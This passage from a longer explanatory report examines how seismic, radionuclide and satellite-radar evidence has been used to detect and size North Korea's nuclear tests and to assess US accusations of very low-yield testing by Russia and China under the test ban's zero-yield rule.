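In 2015 the seismologists Zhang and Wen reported finding a seismic event at the test site at 00:08:45 GMT on 12 May 2010, about nine minutes after the period that Schaff and colleagues had searched. According to *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*, by Kim, Richards and colleagues, Zhang and Wen compared records from Chinese stations only 80 to 200 kilometres away with those of known nuclear tests, and added up the results for each point on a grid of possible locations. The best match was less than a kilometre from the 2009 test. They gave the event a magnitude of 1.44 and, from its P and S waves, identified it as a nuclear explosion with a yield of 2.9 tonnes, plus or minus 0.8.

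The yield depends heavily on an assumed depth of 230 metres. Zhang and Wen's formula was

magnitude = 4.25 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y − 0.7875 log₁₀ [*h* / (120 Y^(1/3))]

where *h* is the depth in metres. The last term allows for the weaker signal from an explosion buried deeper than usual for its size. Leaving it out would reduce the estimate to about 0.2 tonnes, and a depth of 60 metres would give about one tonne. Kim and colleagues think the uncertainty could be as much as a factor of five, so an error of 0.8 tonnes is far too small. And as in 2006, seismic waves alone couldn't show that an explosion was nuclear.

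Hardly anyone now doubts that the event happened. Koch, of Germany's geological institute, found matching signals at three stations whose data are public. Kim and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University's Lamont-Doherty observatory, found it in the records of a temporary Canadian-run network in China. They rejected Zhang and Wen's location and identification of the event, and estimated that it occurred 4 to 10 kilometres southwest of the 2009 test.

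To identify it, they measured the ratio of P waves to S waves for 12 earthquakes and 12 explosions at Mudanjiang and looked for the combination of frequencies that best separated the two groups. Their best formula was

D = −4.33 + 14.43 r₆ − 16.77 r₇ − 12.04 r₈ + 45.91 r₉

where r₆ is the logarithm of the P-to-S ratio at 6 hertz, and so on. A positive D indicates an explosion and a negative D an earthquake. If the ratio is the same at all four frequencies, the dividing line is where the P waves are about 1.4 times as large as the S waves. The formula classified all 24 events correctly, with an estimated error rate of 0.57%. At the temporary stations, the 2006 and 2009 tests came out as explosions and the event of 12 May as an earthquake. A simpler version of the formula gave the same answer for the event when they applied it to Zhang and Wen's own measurements.

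The 0.57% error rate is too optimistic for this event, though, because Mudanjiang had no usable record of it and the formula had to be used on data from other stations. When Kim and colleagues tried the Mudanjiang formula on data from a second temporary network, it misclassified two of four explosions as earthquakes. They attributed the errors to poor records and doubts about what some of the events were. They wrote that they were not claiming "rigorous evidence" of an earthquake. Their result makes an earthquake more likely than an explosion, but not by as much as the error rate suggests.

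The timing is a problem for De Geer's use of the North Korean newspaper. 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015) notes that the fusion announcement was first reported more than seven hours before the seismic event, so the announcement can't have been about that event. The article also found satellite images of the site inconclusive.

Supporters of the claim now argue for a much smaller test, of about half a tonne to one tonne, perhaps in a steel chamber near a tunnel entrance. A test that small is consistent with the seismic limits, but it is also harder to disprove. Even if the event of 12 May was an earthquake, the barium still needs an explanation, and critics have concentrated on the seismic evidence instead of providing one. A tiny test is a reasonable but unproven explanation.

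### Xenon from reactors and medical-isotope plants

Without the barium, the claim would be much weaker, because civil nuclear plants release the same xenon isotopes. Wright collected background measurements made before the 2010 episode, shown here in mBq/m³:

| Station | Samples | Average Xe-133 | Highest Xe-133 | Highest Xe-135 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takasaki, Japan | 1,088 | 0.22 | 4.77 | 0.56 |
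| Beijing, China | 144 | 0.15 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| Guangzhou, China | 689 | 0.29 | 17.02 | 0.95 |
| Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia | 30 | 0.09 | 0.56 | none |

Geojin's Xe-133 reading of 2.45 was high but not unheard of in the region. Its Xe-135 reading of 10.01 was more than ten times the highest in the table.

Medical-isotope plants are an especially troublesome source of xenon. They irradiate uranium for a few days and then dissolve it in acid to extract molybdenum-99, which hospitals use for scans. The acid also releases the xenon soon after it forms, whereas xenon in a power reactor has usually built up over months. Kirchner and colleagues note that emissions from these plants can have isotope ratios indistinguishable from those of a nuclear explosion.

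But they are an unlikely source for the Geojin sample. The ratio of Xe-135 to Xe-133 falls below about 2 or 3 by the end of the irradiation, and then halves every ten hours. The ratio in the Geojin sample was 4.1. Wright cites samples taken in November 2008 from the chimney of a plant in Sydney, with ratios between 0.004 and 0.072. In Melbourne, hundreds of kilometres away, the highest ratio in ten samples was 0.16.

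A reactor that has just started up is a better candidate. Its ratio can reach about 70 in the first few hours and settles at around 0.25 after a month or two. The ratio takes about 40 hours to fall from 70 to Geojin's 4.1, long enough for the gas to drift 800 kilometres in a light wind. Japan's Monju reactor restarted on 6 May 2010 after a long shutdown, and several of its alarms went off over the following days. But the operators called them false alarms, and none of the air that Wright traced from the reactor reached Korea.

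Plants can reduce these emissions by delaying the gas's release. Kirchner and colleagues describe German reactors that pass contaminated air through a retention system, which holds krypton for about 60 hours before release. Holding xenon for 30 days would remove all the Xe-135 and leave only about 2% of the Xe-133.

Records of a plant's chimney emissions would also help, because analysts could use them to calculate how much xenon should reach each station. After North Korea's 2006 test, weekly release records from Canada's Chalk River site helped analysts rule it out as the source of the xenon at Yellowknife. For a 12-hour sample like Geojin's, analysts would need daily or even hourly figures. Wright relied instead on wind calculations, the unusual isotope ratios and the argument that reactor leaks are hard to keep secret for long.

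## North Korea 2016 and 2017: estimating the size of larger tests

North Korea's explosions of 2016 and 2017 were easy to detect, unlike the supposed test of 2010, but their size was harder to establish. Published estimates for the largest, on 3 September 2017, range from 30 to 600 kilotons, largely because seismologists had to make assumptions about the rock and the depth of the explosion.

### The two tests of 2016

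The test of 6 January 2016 closely resembled the one in 2013. CTBTO's *2016 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2016) gives a magnitude of mb 4.85 and says analysts used data from 77 seismic stations. That magnitude corresponds to about 3.4 kilotons under the Semipalatinsk relation. North Korea said it had tested a hydrogen bomb, which gets part of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be far more powerful than a bomb that only splits heavy ones. In March the CTBTO said that several radionuclide measurements could have come from the test or from other sources, so they were inconclusive.

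The test of 9 September 2016 was larger. Over 100 stations contributed to the analysis, and CTBTO's *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2016) gives a magnitude of 5.1, or 7.4 kilotons by the same relation. It mentions no xenon detection.

### From magnitude 6.1 or 6.3 to kilotons

The explosion of 3 September 2017 occurred at 03:30 GMT. According to CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017), the first automatic estimate used 36 seismic stations and gave a magnitude of 5.8. Analysts raised this to 6.1 in the reviewed bulletin, which included detections at 41 primary and 90 auxiliary seismic stations. The bulletin placed the explosion within an area of 109 square kilometres. USGS's *M 6.3 Nuclear Explosion* (2017) gives a magnitude of 6.3.

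The Semipalatinsk relation, mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y, gives a yield Y of about 160 kilotons for a magnitude of 6.1 and about 290 kilotons for 6.3. The automatic magnitude of 5.8 would have given only 63 kilotons. CSIS's *North Korea Conducts 6th Nuclear Test* reports that South Korea's weather agency initially made a similar estimate of 50 to 60 kilotons.

In *Yield Estimates for the Six North Korean Nuclear Tests*, by Voytan, Lay and colleagues, the USGS magnitude is 0.2 higher than the CTBTO's for all six tests, so the gap has little to do with this particular explosion. Mixing the two scales can therefore mislead. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Claims Hydrogen Bomb Test* compared the CTBTO's 4.85 for January 2016 with 5.1 for the 2013 test, but 5.1 is the USGS figure. On either agency's own scale, the two tests were practically the same size.

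### Rock, depth and echoes

The yield estimate depends as much on the choice of relation between magnitude and yield as on the choice of magnitude. NORSAR's *Summing up the nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* keeps the slope of 0.75 but replaces the constant of 4.45 with 4.3, a value for Novaya Zemlya. This raises the estimate for mb 6.1 from 160 to 250 kilotons. The Nevada relation would give about 490 kilotons. The CTBTO, which doesn't usually publish yields, gave a range of 100 to 600 kilotons, according to the Pittsburgh radio station WESA (2017).

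The rock around an explosion determines how much of the energy becomes seismic waves, and rock also absorbs some of those waves on their way to a station. Dry, porous rock converts less of the energy than hard, wet rock does. Geologists think the core of Mount Mantap is granite or diorite, which should convert it well. But Voytan and colleagues' modelling suggests fairly strong absorption on the way to stations, which raises the yield needed to explain a given signal.

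A deeper explosion pushes against more pressure from the rock above, so it opens a smaller cavity and makes weaker waves. Most of the tests behind the usual relations were only about as deep as containment required, whereas North Korea tunnelled into a mountain and put even small devices under hundreds of metres of rock. Voytan and colleagues estimate a depth of 710 metres for each of the last three tests, assuming that the tunnels sloped gently upward so that water could drain.

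The depth term in Zhang and Wen's formula for the tiny 2010 event gives an idea of how much depth affects the estimates. Adding it to the Semipalatinsk relation, with a depth of 710 metres, raises the estimate for September 2016 from 7.4 to about 17 kilotons. The 2017 estimate rises only from 160 to 170 kilotons, because an explosion that large needs to be buried about 650 metres deep anyway. Unusual depth can therefore make North Korea's smaller tests seem much smaller than they were, but it explains little of the disagreement about the largest one.

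An echo from the mountain's surface follows the direct P wave by only about a quarter of a second, so distant stations record the two almost as one. In simulations by Gaebler, Ceranna and colleagues (*A multi-technology analysis of the 2017 North Korean nuclear test*, 2019), the shape of Mount Mantap focused this echo and made the combined wave about 1.3 times as large, which adds 0.1 to the magnitude. They think the standard corrections for distance, which assume an earthquake, could add another 0.2.

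Gaebler and colleagues measured a magnitude of 6.2, which gave 400 kilotons by a relation for Novaya Zemlya. Subtracting 0.3 from the magnitude reduced the estimate to 160 kilotons. Of that 0.3, the 0.2 for distance error is debatable. If seismologists applied the same distance corrections to the Novaya Zemlya explosions, the relation already allows for the error. Subtracting only the 0.1 for the mountain would leave about 290 kilotons.

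### Comparing the tests with one another

Voytan and colleagues tried to avoid some of these problems by modelling the waves directly. They began with the first quarter-second of the high-frequency P waves, which the echo hardly affects, and got 221 kilotons, with a range of 148 to 328. *Yield estimate (230 kt) for a Mueller-Murphy model* (Chaves, Lay and Voytan, 2018) had estimated 230 kilotons, give or take 50, for an assumed depth of 750 metres. The two results are not independent, because Voytan and colleagues took their figure for absorption from the 2018 paper.

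They then compared the tests in pairs. A seismogram combines the pulse that leaves the explosion with the changes that the path and the instrument make to it. For two neighbouring explosions recorded at one station, those changes are nearly the same, so

record of A ∗ pulse of B = record of B ∗ pulse of A

where ∗ stands for convolution, the operation that applies one signal to another as a filter. Voytan and colleagues calculated theoretical pulses for many yields and looked for the pair that made the two sides match best.

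This method is good at measuring the ratio between two yields. In the preferred estimates, the 2017 explosion was about 13 times as large as the one in September 2016. Converting ratios to kilotons requires assuming one yield. The 2017 estimate of 250 kilotons is based on a yield of 18.8 kilotons for September 2016, which came from the first method. If that figure is wrong, the other five estimates are wrong too. No outside scientists have measured a yield on site in North Korea, as American and Soviet teams did at each other's test sites in 1988.

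### The movement of Mount Mantap

Satellite radar provided evidence independent of seismic waves. The satellite sends radio pulses to the ground and records their reflections, and analysts compare images from before and after an event. The most sensitive method, interferometry, compares the phase of the returning waves (where each wave is in its cycle) and can reveal ground movements of a few millimetres. It fails where the surface has changed too much between the two images.

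Interferometry had worked for the January 2016 test. Wei (2017), in *Location and source characteristics of the 2016 January 6 North Korean nuclear test*, reported the first measurement since 1992 of ground movement from a nuclear test. The movement could have been a landslide of up to 10 centimetres across one square kilometre, or uplift from the explosion itself.

In 2017 the middle of the mountain moved too far for this method. *The rise, collapse, and compaction of Mt. Mantap* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2018) instead measured how far small patches of ground had shifted between radar images, to within about 5 to 10 centimetres. Images from four satellite tracks gave the movement in three dimensions. The ground had moved outward by up to 3.5 metres, and the top had sunk by about half a metre. The movement was nearly horizontal and did not follow the slopes, so landslides could not account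 for it.

Wang and colleagues then looked for an underground source that would move the surface in this way. The best fit was an expanding and partly collapsing sphere, 300 metres in radius and centred 450 metres below the summit, plus a larger zone where broken rock slowly settled. Combining that depth with seismic data gave a yield of 191 kilotons. Moving the source 100 metres up or down changed the estimate only to 171 or 209 kilotons, but the much larger uncertainty in the seismic data widened the range to 120–304 kilotons. Radar therefore located the explosion to within about 50 metres horizontally but left most of the uncertainty about its yield.

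The explosion may also have been deeper. The height of the tunnel entrance suggests a depth of 600 to 700 metres, and Wang and colleagues say the surface movement may indicate a spot above the explosion, where the rock was most damaged. If their yield estimates keep rising with depth at the same rate, another 150 metres would add roughly 30 kilotons.

An Indian team led by K. M. Sreejith used radar to estimate a depth of 540 metres, a cavity radius of 66 metres and a yield of 245 to 271 kilotons, according to the Royal Astronomical Society's *Space-based radar suggests North Korean nuke equivalent to '17 Hiroshimas'*. The yield range looks too narrow, although the society calls the estimate more precise than those from conventional seismic methods. If yield is proportional to the cavity's volume, a range this narrow requires knowing the radius to within about a metre. The two radar studies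 differ by 90 metres on the depth.

American intelligence estimated the yield of the 2017 test at 140 kilotons. The American Geophysical Union's *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests* notes that such estimates usually carry an uncertainty of a factor of two, which here gives a range of 70 to 280 kilotons.

| Estimate for September 2017 | Yield (kilotons) | Method |
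|---|---|---|
| South Korea's weather agency | 50–60 | Early seismic estimate |
| US intelligence | 140 (70–280) | Unpublished |
| Wang and colleagues | 191 (120–304) | Seismic waves, with depth from radar |
| Chaves and colleagues | 230 (180–280) | Model of distant P waves |
| Voytan and colleagues | 221 (148–328) | Model of high-frequency P waves |
| Voytan and colleagues | 250 (215–300) | Comparison with the other tests |
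| NORSAR | 250 | Magnitude 6.1, Novaya Zemlya constant |
| Sreejith's team | 245–271 | Radar |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 160–400 | Magnitude 6.2, with and without corrections |
| CTBTO | 100–600 | Seismic magnitude |

Estimates from most of the detailed studies overlap between about 200 and 280 kilotons. The limited depth of rock at the site is a weak reason to doubt much higher values. 38 North's *North Korea’s Next Nuclear Test* (2022) cites a calculation, based on a standard rule for burial depth, that the 800 metres of rock available could contain up to 282 kilotons.

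### The collapse and the later earthquakes

About eight and a half minutes after the explosion, stations recorded a second event two magnitude units smaller. Wang and colleagues placed it roughly 700 metres south of the first. They found that its seismograms, multiplied by −60, closely matched those of the explosion. The minus sign means the ground moved inward where the explosion had pushed it outward, as it would in a collapse.

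Walter and colleagues add that the event was roughly the size expected from the collapse of a cavity like the one the explosion should have made. Similar collapses followed tests in Nevada. In 1982, the cavity from a 138-kiloton test called Atrisco collapsed after about 20 minutes and left a crater 359 metres wide. Mount Mantap sank but did not form a classic crater. The ratio of P to S waves would have classified the North Korean collapse as an earthquake, so Walter and colleagues also compared low-frequency with high-frequency S waves. The collapse had unusually little high-frequency energy, which distinguished it from both earthquakes and explosions.

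By late April 2018 the IMS had detected more than 30 smaller events near the site. The largest that Walter and colleagues examined, on 23 September 2017, had a magnitude of 3.4, which would correspond to an explosion of about 40 tonnes by the Semipalatinsk relation. Its P and S waves looked like an earthquake's. The events were 4 to 8 kilometres north of the test site and did not die away as aftershocks normally do, and some related ones had happened as early as 2014. Walter and colleagues therefore avoid calling them aftershocks, though they accept that the tests may have set them off. *North Korea’s 2017 Bomb Test Set Off Later Earthquakes, New Analysis Finds* (Krajick, 2018) reports research that attributes eight months of shocks on a previously unmapped fault to the 2017 test.

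### The hydrogen bomb claim and the search for xenon

North Korea said the 2017 device was a two-stage hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off a separate fusion stage. Seismic and radar data can show roughly how much energy an explosion released, but not whether fission or fusion supplied it. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a British fission device, boosted with a little fusion fuel, reached 720 kilotons in 1957, well above any estimate for North Korea. NORSAR thought the 2017 claim more credible than the one in 2016 because hydrogen bombs usually produce larger explosions. That reasoning is sound, but it shows only that a hydrogen bomb was more likely, not that North Korea tested one.

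South Korea found the first possible radioactive evidence. Five days after the test, its nuclear safety commission reported xenon-133 at 0.43 mBq/m³, according to The Korea Post. By 13 September, it had detected the isotope nine times at a station in the northeast and four times at sea, and it attributed the gas to the test (The Japan Times, 2017). It could not tell what kind of bomb North Korea had tested because it found no other xenon isotopes and no tritium, a form of hydrogen used in fusion weapons (Daily Sabah, 2017). The lack of tritium is only weak evidence against a hydrogen bomb, because the gas may have stayed trapped inside the mountain.

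The link to the test is doubtful too. A reading of 0.43 is not unusual near the border, where a Swedish team measured up to 0.9 in ordinary air in the winter after the 2006 test. Gaebler and colleagues traced the air in seven of the South Korean samples backward and found that North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon fit as a common source, but the test site did not.

The IMS had little chance of detecting a prompt leak, because the wind would have carried the gas past Takasaki in Japan and towards Ussuriysk in Russia, where the xenon station was out of operation. After the Ussuriysk station resumed operation, it recorded three small peaks of Xe-133, on 5, 19 and 26 October, all on days when the German team's weather model predicted that gas from the test site could arrive. A leak of about 10¹¹ becquerels would have been enough to produce these peaks. Ross, Gaebler and Ceranna think some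 of this xenon may have seeped from the cavity, but without a clear detection of Xe-131m they could not rule out other sources. The CTBTO said in April 2018 that it had detected no radioactivity from the test.

### The six tests

The magnitudes in the table are the CTBTO's. The yields are Voytan and colleagues' preferred estimates, followed by the range they found in earlier studies. That range leaves out the highest figures for 2017.

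| Date | Magnitude (mb) | Yield (kilotons) | Radionuclide result and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 1.4 (0.5–2) | Xenon in South Korea after about 3 days and in Canada after 12 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.52 | 5.0 (1–10.5) | None reported |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 13.2 (7.5–32.5) | Xenon in Japan after 55 days and in Russia after 59 |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.85 | 11.2 (2–24.4) | Inconclusive measurements within about 2 months |
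| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 18.8 (3–115) | None reported |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 250 (30–300) | Xenon in South Korea after 4–7 days, probably from another source; possible leak detected in Russia after 32–53 days |

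## The zero-yield rule and accusations that sensors cannot settle

North Korea's largest test had a yield of about 250 kilotons. The test ban also covers explosions more than a hundred million times smaller, with no more energy than a kilogram or two of TNT. From a distance, such a test looks the same as a legal experiment. The United States has accused Russia, and more recently China, of breaking the ban with tests too small for the IMS to identify.

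### Where the treaty draws the line

When an atom of uranium or plutonium splits, it releases a few neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The average number that do so is called *k*. If there are N₀ neutrons at the start, then after *n* rounds of splitting there are

N = N₀ × *k*ⁿ

A chain reaction with *k* below 1 is subcritical and dies out. If *k* is 0.9, for example, 38,000 neutrons fall to about one after 100 rounds. A chain reaction with *k* above 1 is supercritical and grows until the material flies apart. If *k* is 1.1, one neutron becomes about 14,000 after 100 rounds.

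The zero-yield rule puts the limit at *k* = 1. The American wording, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, bans "any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind". The name "zero-yield" is slightly misleading, because plutonium always gives off some energy. In under five minutes, radioactive decay in 8 kilograms of it releases as much energy as a gram of TNT. A subcritical experiment also causes some fission.

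In a subcritical experiment, chemical explosives squeeze nuclear material while *k* stays below 1. The United States carried out 28 of these in Nevada between 1997 and August 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. A hydronuclear test is similar, but *k* briefly rises slightly above 1. The zero-yield rule bans this as a nuclear explosion, even if the chain reaction releases less energy than the chemical explosives.

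### How the nuclear powers arrived at zero

In early 1995 most of the nuclear powers wanted to keep some very small tests. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, gives the limits they favoured or would accept:

| Country | Largest permitted yield (TNT equivalent) |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms (4 pounds) |
| United Kingdom | 40–50 kilograms |
| Russia | up to 10 tonnes |
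| France | 100–300 tonnes, reportedly |
| China | none |

The American limit was unpopular because other countries believed that US laboratories were advanced enough to learn a lot from tests that small. Any limit of this kind would also have been arbitrary, since a chain reaction that doubles with every round needs only about 19 more doublings to go from 1.8 kilograms to a kiloton. The point at which a chain reaction starts to grow, by contrast, is a physical boundary.

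France gave up its threshold on 10 August 1995, and President Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban" the next day. The Acronym Institute explains that the five powers could not agree on a small limit, which left either zero, which the non-nuclear countries wanted, or a much higher limit.

The negotiators never wrote the zero-yield reading into the treaty. Goldblat (1997) describes the dispute over whether the undefined term "nuclear explosion" covered hydronuclear experiments. According to the U.S. State Department (2020), every recognised nuclear-weapon state said publicly that the treaty was zero-yield, but they never agreed in writing on what that meant. A group of senior figures who support the treaty said through the CTBTO (2019) that all signatories share the zero-yield understanding. Both statements can be true, since states can agree on a phrase without agreeing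 on exactly which experiments it covers. The five nuclear-weapon states later tried to settle the definitions but failed.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which still binds the United States and Russia, defines an explosion differently. Its protocol describes one as the release of nuclear energy from an "explosive canister", the container or covering of the device. The United States takes this to mean that the canister physically breaks. Under that reading, Russia would not even have to report a supercritical test that stays inside its canister, although the test would violate the zero-yield rule.

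### What a very small test is worth

A 2012 study by the US National Academies considered what weapon designers could learn at different yields. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, summarises its conclusions:

| Yield | Possible uses |
|---|---|
| Just above *k* = 1 | Safety tests, some problems in design software, checking some unboosted fission designs |
| Up to 100 tonnes | Safety tests, developing low-yield unboosted fission weapons |
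| 100 tonnes to 1 kiloton | Improved implosion designs, proof tests of compact weapons |

("Unboosted" means without the small amount of fusion fuel that many modern weapons use to increase the fission yield.)

The tests that are hardest to detect are therefore the least useful, but they still have some value. The State Department thinks supercritical tests would help Russia improve its weapons. Other specialists quoted in a Carnegie Endowment press digest thought significant Russian cheating was unlikely, because Russian warheads have robust designs and the small gains would not justify the political damage of getting caught. That argument is stronger for tests with yields of many tonnes than for hydronuclear tests, which are much less likely to be detected.

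### The Kara Sea event of August 1997

A dispute arose less than a year after the treaty opened for signature. On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded a small event near Russia's test site on Novaya Zemlya. American satellites had also seen activity at the site, and US officials suspected a nuclear test. Russia said the event was an earthquake.

Seismologists soon placed it under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site. It had a magnitude of about 3.5, equivalent to an explosion of roughly 50 to 90 tonnes in hard rock. The relative strength of its P and S waves was consistent with an earthquake. In November a panel of outside experts convened by the CIA concluded that the event was not nuclear and was almost certainly unrelated to the activity at the test site.

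The sensors worked well here because there was a signal to locate and analyse. Officials had linked the seismic event to activity at the test site that happened at about the same time. But the seismic data didn't show what people at the site had been doing, so ruling out the event as a nuclear test left that activity unexplained.

### American findings on Russia and China

The next major public accusation was not based on a seismic event. In May 2019 Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), said Russia was probably breaking the zero-yield standard, in a speech transcribed in Heinrichs's *The Arms Control Landscape*. When Heinrichs, his host at the Hudson Institute, asked for details, he made the weaker claim that Russia's facilities had the capacity to go beyond zero yield. Two weeks later the agency made a firmer claim in its *DIA Statement on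 Lt. Gen. Ashley's Remarks at Hudson Institute* (2019).

The U.S. State Department's annual report, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), uses "violation" for a breach of a binding agreement. It uses "adherence" for promises not to test, because these are political commitments. It uses "concern" when the department has reason to suspect a breach but is too uncertain to reach a conclusion.

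The table compares the wording of Ashley's speech, the DIA's June statement and two of the State Department's reports.

| Date | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | "probably is not adhering" to its moratorium in line with zero yield | Facts that "raise questions" |
| June 2019 | "has conducted nuclear weapons tests that have created nuclear yield" | Information that would "naturally raise questions" |
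| 2020 | Experiments that "created nuclear yield" and "are not consistent" with the US standard | Activities that "raise concerns regarding its adherence" |
| April 2025 | No new issues, but the US "remains concerned" | No new issues, but the US "remains concerned" |

The State Department's 2020 finding that Russia had broken the zero-yield standard covered the whole period since 1996, but the department said it did not know "how many, if any" supercritical experiments Russia had conducted in 2019. In 2025 it said its earlier reports had found that Russia conducted supercritical tests without notifying the United States.

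The finding on China was weaker. In August 2019 the State Department said that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", a phrase that could include legal subcritical work. In 2020 it listed digging at Lop Nur, China's test site, possible preparations for year-round use of the site, explosive containment chambers, and interruptions in data from Chinese IMS stations. Those stations had sent nothing to Vienna for more than a year, until August 2019, but the department wrote that the missing data had "other, more plausible explanations" than a hidden test. In February 2026 the United States directly accused China of a nuclear test for the first time, over an event in June 2020.

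Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, responded to the 2020 report by saying Russia had not departed from its moratorium obligations, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported that China also denied low-yield testing and that both governments made counter-accusations about the American programme. The center also corrected news stories that had overstated the finding on China, because the United States had not concluded that China conducted any nuclear-yield test in 2019.

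Other outside specialists were sceptical too. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Questions Russian CTBT Compliance* calls Ashley's claim a significant shift from recent American assessments. The Federation of American Scientists criticised the 2020 report in *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game, Despite Offering Little Evidence*. By contrast, Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, points out that the Biden administration repeated the finding on Russia in 2022. That makes it harder to dismiss as one administration's politics, but the supporting evidence is in classified annexes, so outsiders can't judge it. The public evidence against China is weak, because tunnels, explosive chambers and year-round work would also fit a programme of subcritical experiments like the American one.

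### Why distant sensors can't decide

A hydronuclear test produces very little seismic signal. Liang quotes two specialists at an American weapons laboratory who say the IMS might detect explosions "down to a few tons of TNT yield or less" at a site where records of earlier tests can be used for comparison. A few tons is still around a thousand times the 1.8-kilogram yield that the United States once wanted to allow.

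Greater sensitivity would not solve the problem. Much or most of the shaking from a hydronuclear test comes from its chemical explosive, and a subcritical experiment uses chemical explosive too. A seismometer close enough to record both events might still show no difference between them.

Xenon detection is no more useful. An explosion of 1.8 kilograms would make only about 2 × 10¹⁰ becquerels of Xe-133. Even if all of it escaped, the release would be hundreds of times smaller than what the Chalk River isotope plant in Canada released in an ordinary week in 2006. A test inside a sealed steel vessel might release none.

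Better sensors could, however, make tests of tens or hundreds of tonnes harder to hide. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports an American experiment with chemical explosives meant to improve detection of tests muffled in a cavity. Seismometers near the test sites would also help. According to Newsday, an American official said in February 2026 that China had refused to allow stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States permits near its Nevada site.

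### Instruments and visitors at the test sites

The senior figures who spoke through the CTBTO in 2019 said the best remedy was to bring the treaty into force, which would allow short-notice inspections. Inspections would only partly solve the problem for the smallest tests. There might be no seismic event to justify requesting one, and inspectors might find a tunnel and a steel vessel that could just as well be used for a legal experiment.

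The Arms Control Association (2025) proposes that the five recognised nuclear powers hold technical talks on ways to build confidence about activities at their former test sites. One option would be to place radiation detectors beside an experiment. A growing chain reaction should produce many more neutrons than one that dies out, so a neutron count could help tell them apart. But the count might also reveal something about the weapon design, so the two sides would have to agree on what the detectors could record. They would also need to know that no experiments were happening elsewhere.

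Invited visits are easier to arrange. The U.S. Department of Energy says the United States has shown its Nevada site to the CTBTO's Robert Floyd and has been open about the underground laboratory where it carries out subcritical experiments. The country has also hosted non-governmental experts, according to NNSA, the U.S. nuclear weapons agency. The State Department wrote in 2020 that China was "strongly resistant" when the United States invited the other nuclear powers to begin discussing openness at test sites.

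China has been more open in the past. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2026), a Chinese nuclear physicist who had visited Los Alamos in 1978 later arranged for American scientists and intelligence staff to see nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities, including Lop Nur. The visitors learned about the geology and depth of the test tunnels, which both affect how large an explosion appears to a seismologist.

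A new round of visits may be possible. On 6 October 2026, CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had discussed reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. China first raised the idea in meetings with US officials earlier in the year, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The talks covered US national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, and also touched on test sites, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026). The talks were informal and took place mostly around meetings of the five nuclear powers. Reuters could not confirm CNN's report. The Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026) says Presidents Trump and Xi did not discuss the visits when they met in September.

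A visit to an idle site would prove little about past experiments. Visits would be more useful if the visitors could bring instruments, return at short notice and be present during an experiment. Even a limited visit could show the size of the tunnels and vessels, which would help rule out some of the larger tests a government might be suspected of preparing.

No agreement on visits appears to have followed by early December. In mid-November Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said Russia intended to keep its moratorium but would have to respond if the United States or anyone else tested, according to Life.ru (2026). Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) that he worried when states considered returning to nuclear testing.

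## The seismic events near Lop Nur on 22 June 2020

Until 2026 the United States had only raised concerns about Chinese testing. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden its tests by decoupling, or muffling them in a large underground chamber (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, the official text of the speech). The public evidence comes almost entirely from one seismic station in Kazakhstan, and it isn't enough to show whether he was right.

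### The accusation and the replies

DiNanno gave a date but no time, magnitude or yield. He mentioned yields "in the hundreds of tons", but his wording applied that figure to tests that China was preparing.

Floyd replied for the CTBTO the same day, saying that its monitoring system had not detected any event on 22 June 2020 with the characteristics of a nuclear test and that more detailed analyses had not changed that. On 11 February China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said this "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). But the lack of a detection doesn't rule out the test DiNanno alleged, because he had accused China of muffling a small one and the network can reliably identify tests only down to about 500 tonnes. Li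 also said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the country would start testing "on an equal basis" with others.

On 17 February another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, gave some details at the Hudson Institute. Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, reports that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from the Lop Nur test site, recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He declined to estimate the yield or to say whether the United States had other intelligence.

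The CTBTO then said that its system had detected two very small events at 09:18 GMT that day, 12 seconds apart, but that these data alone could not establish the cause. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, an analysis from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, finds it unclear why the organisation had not mentioned them in its statement 11 days earlier. The two statements are compatible, though, because the first was about identifying a nuclear test and the second was about detecting any event at all. The events also would not have appeared in the CTBTO's reviewed bulletin, which in effect requires detections at three primary stations.

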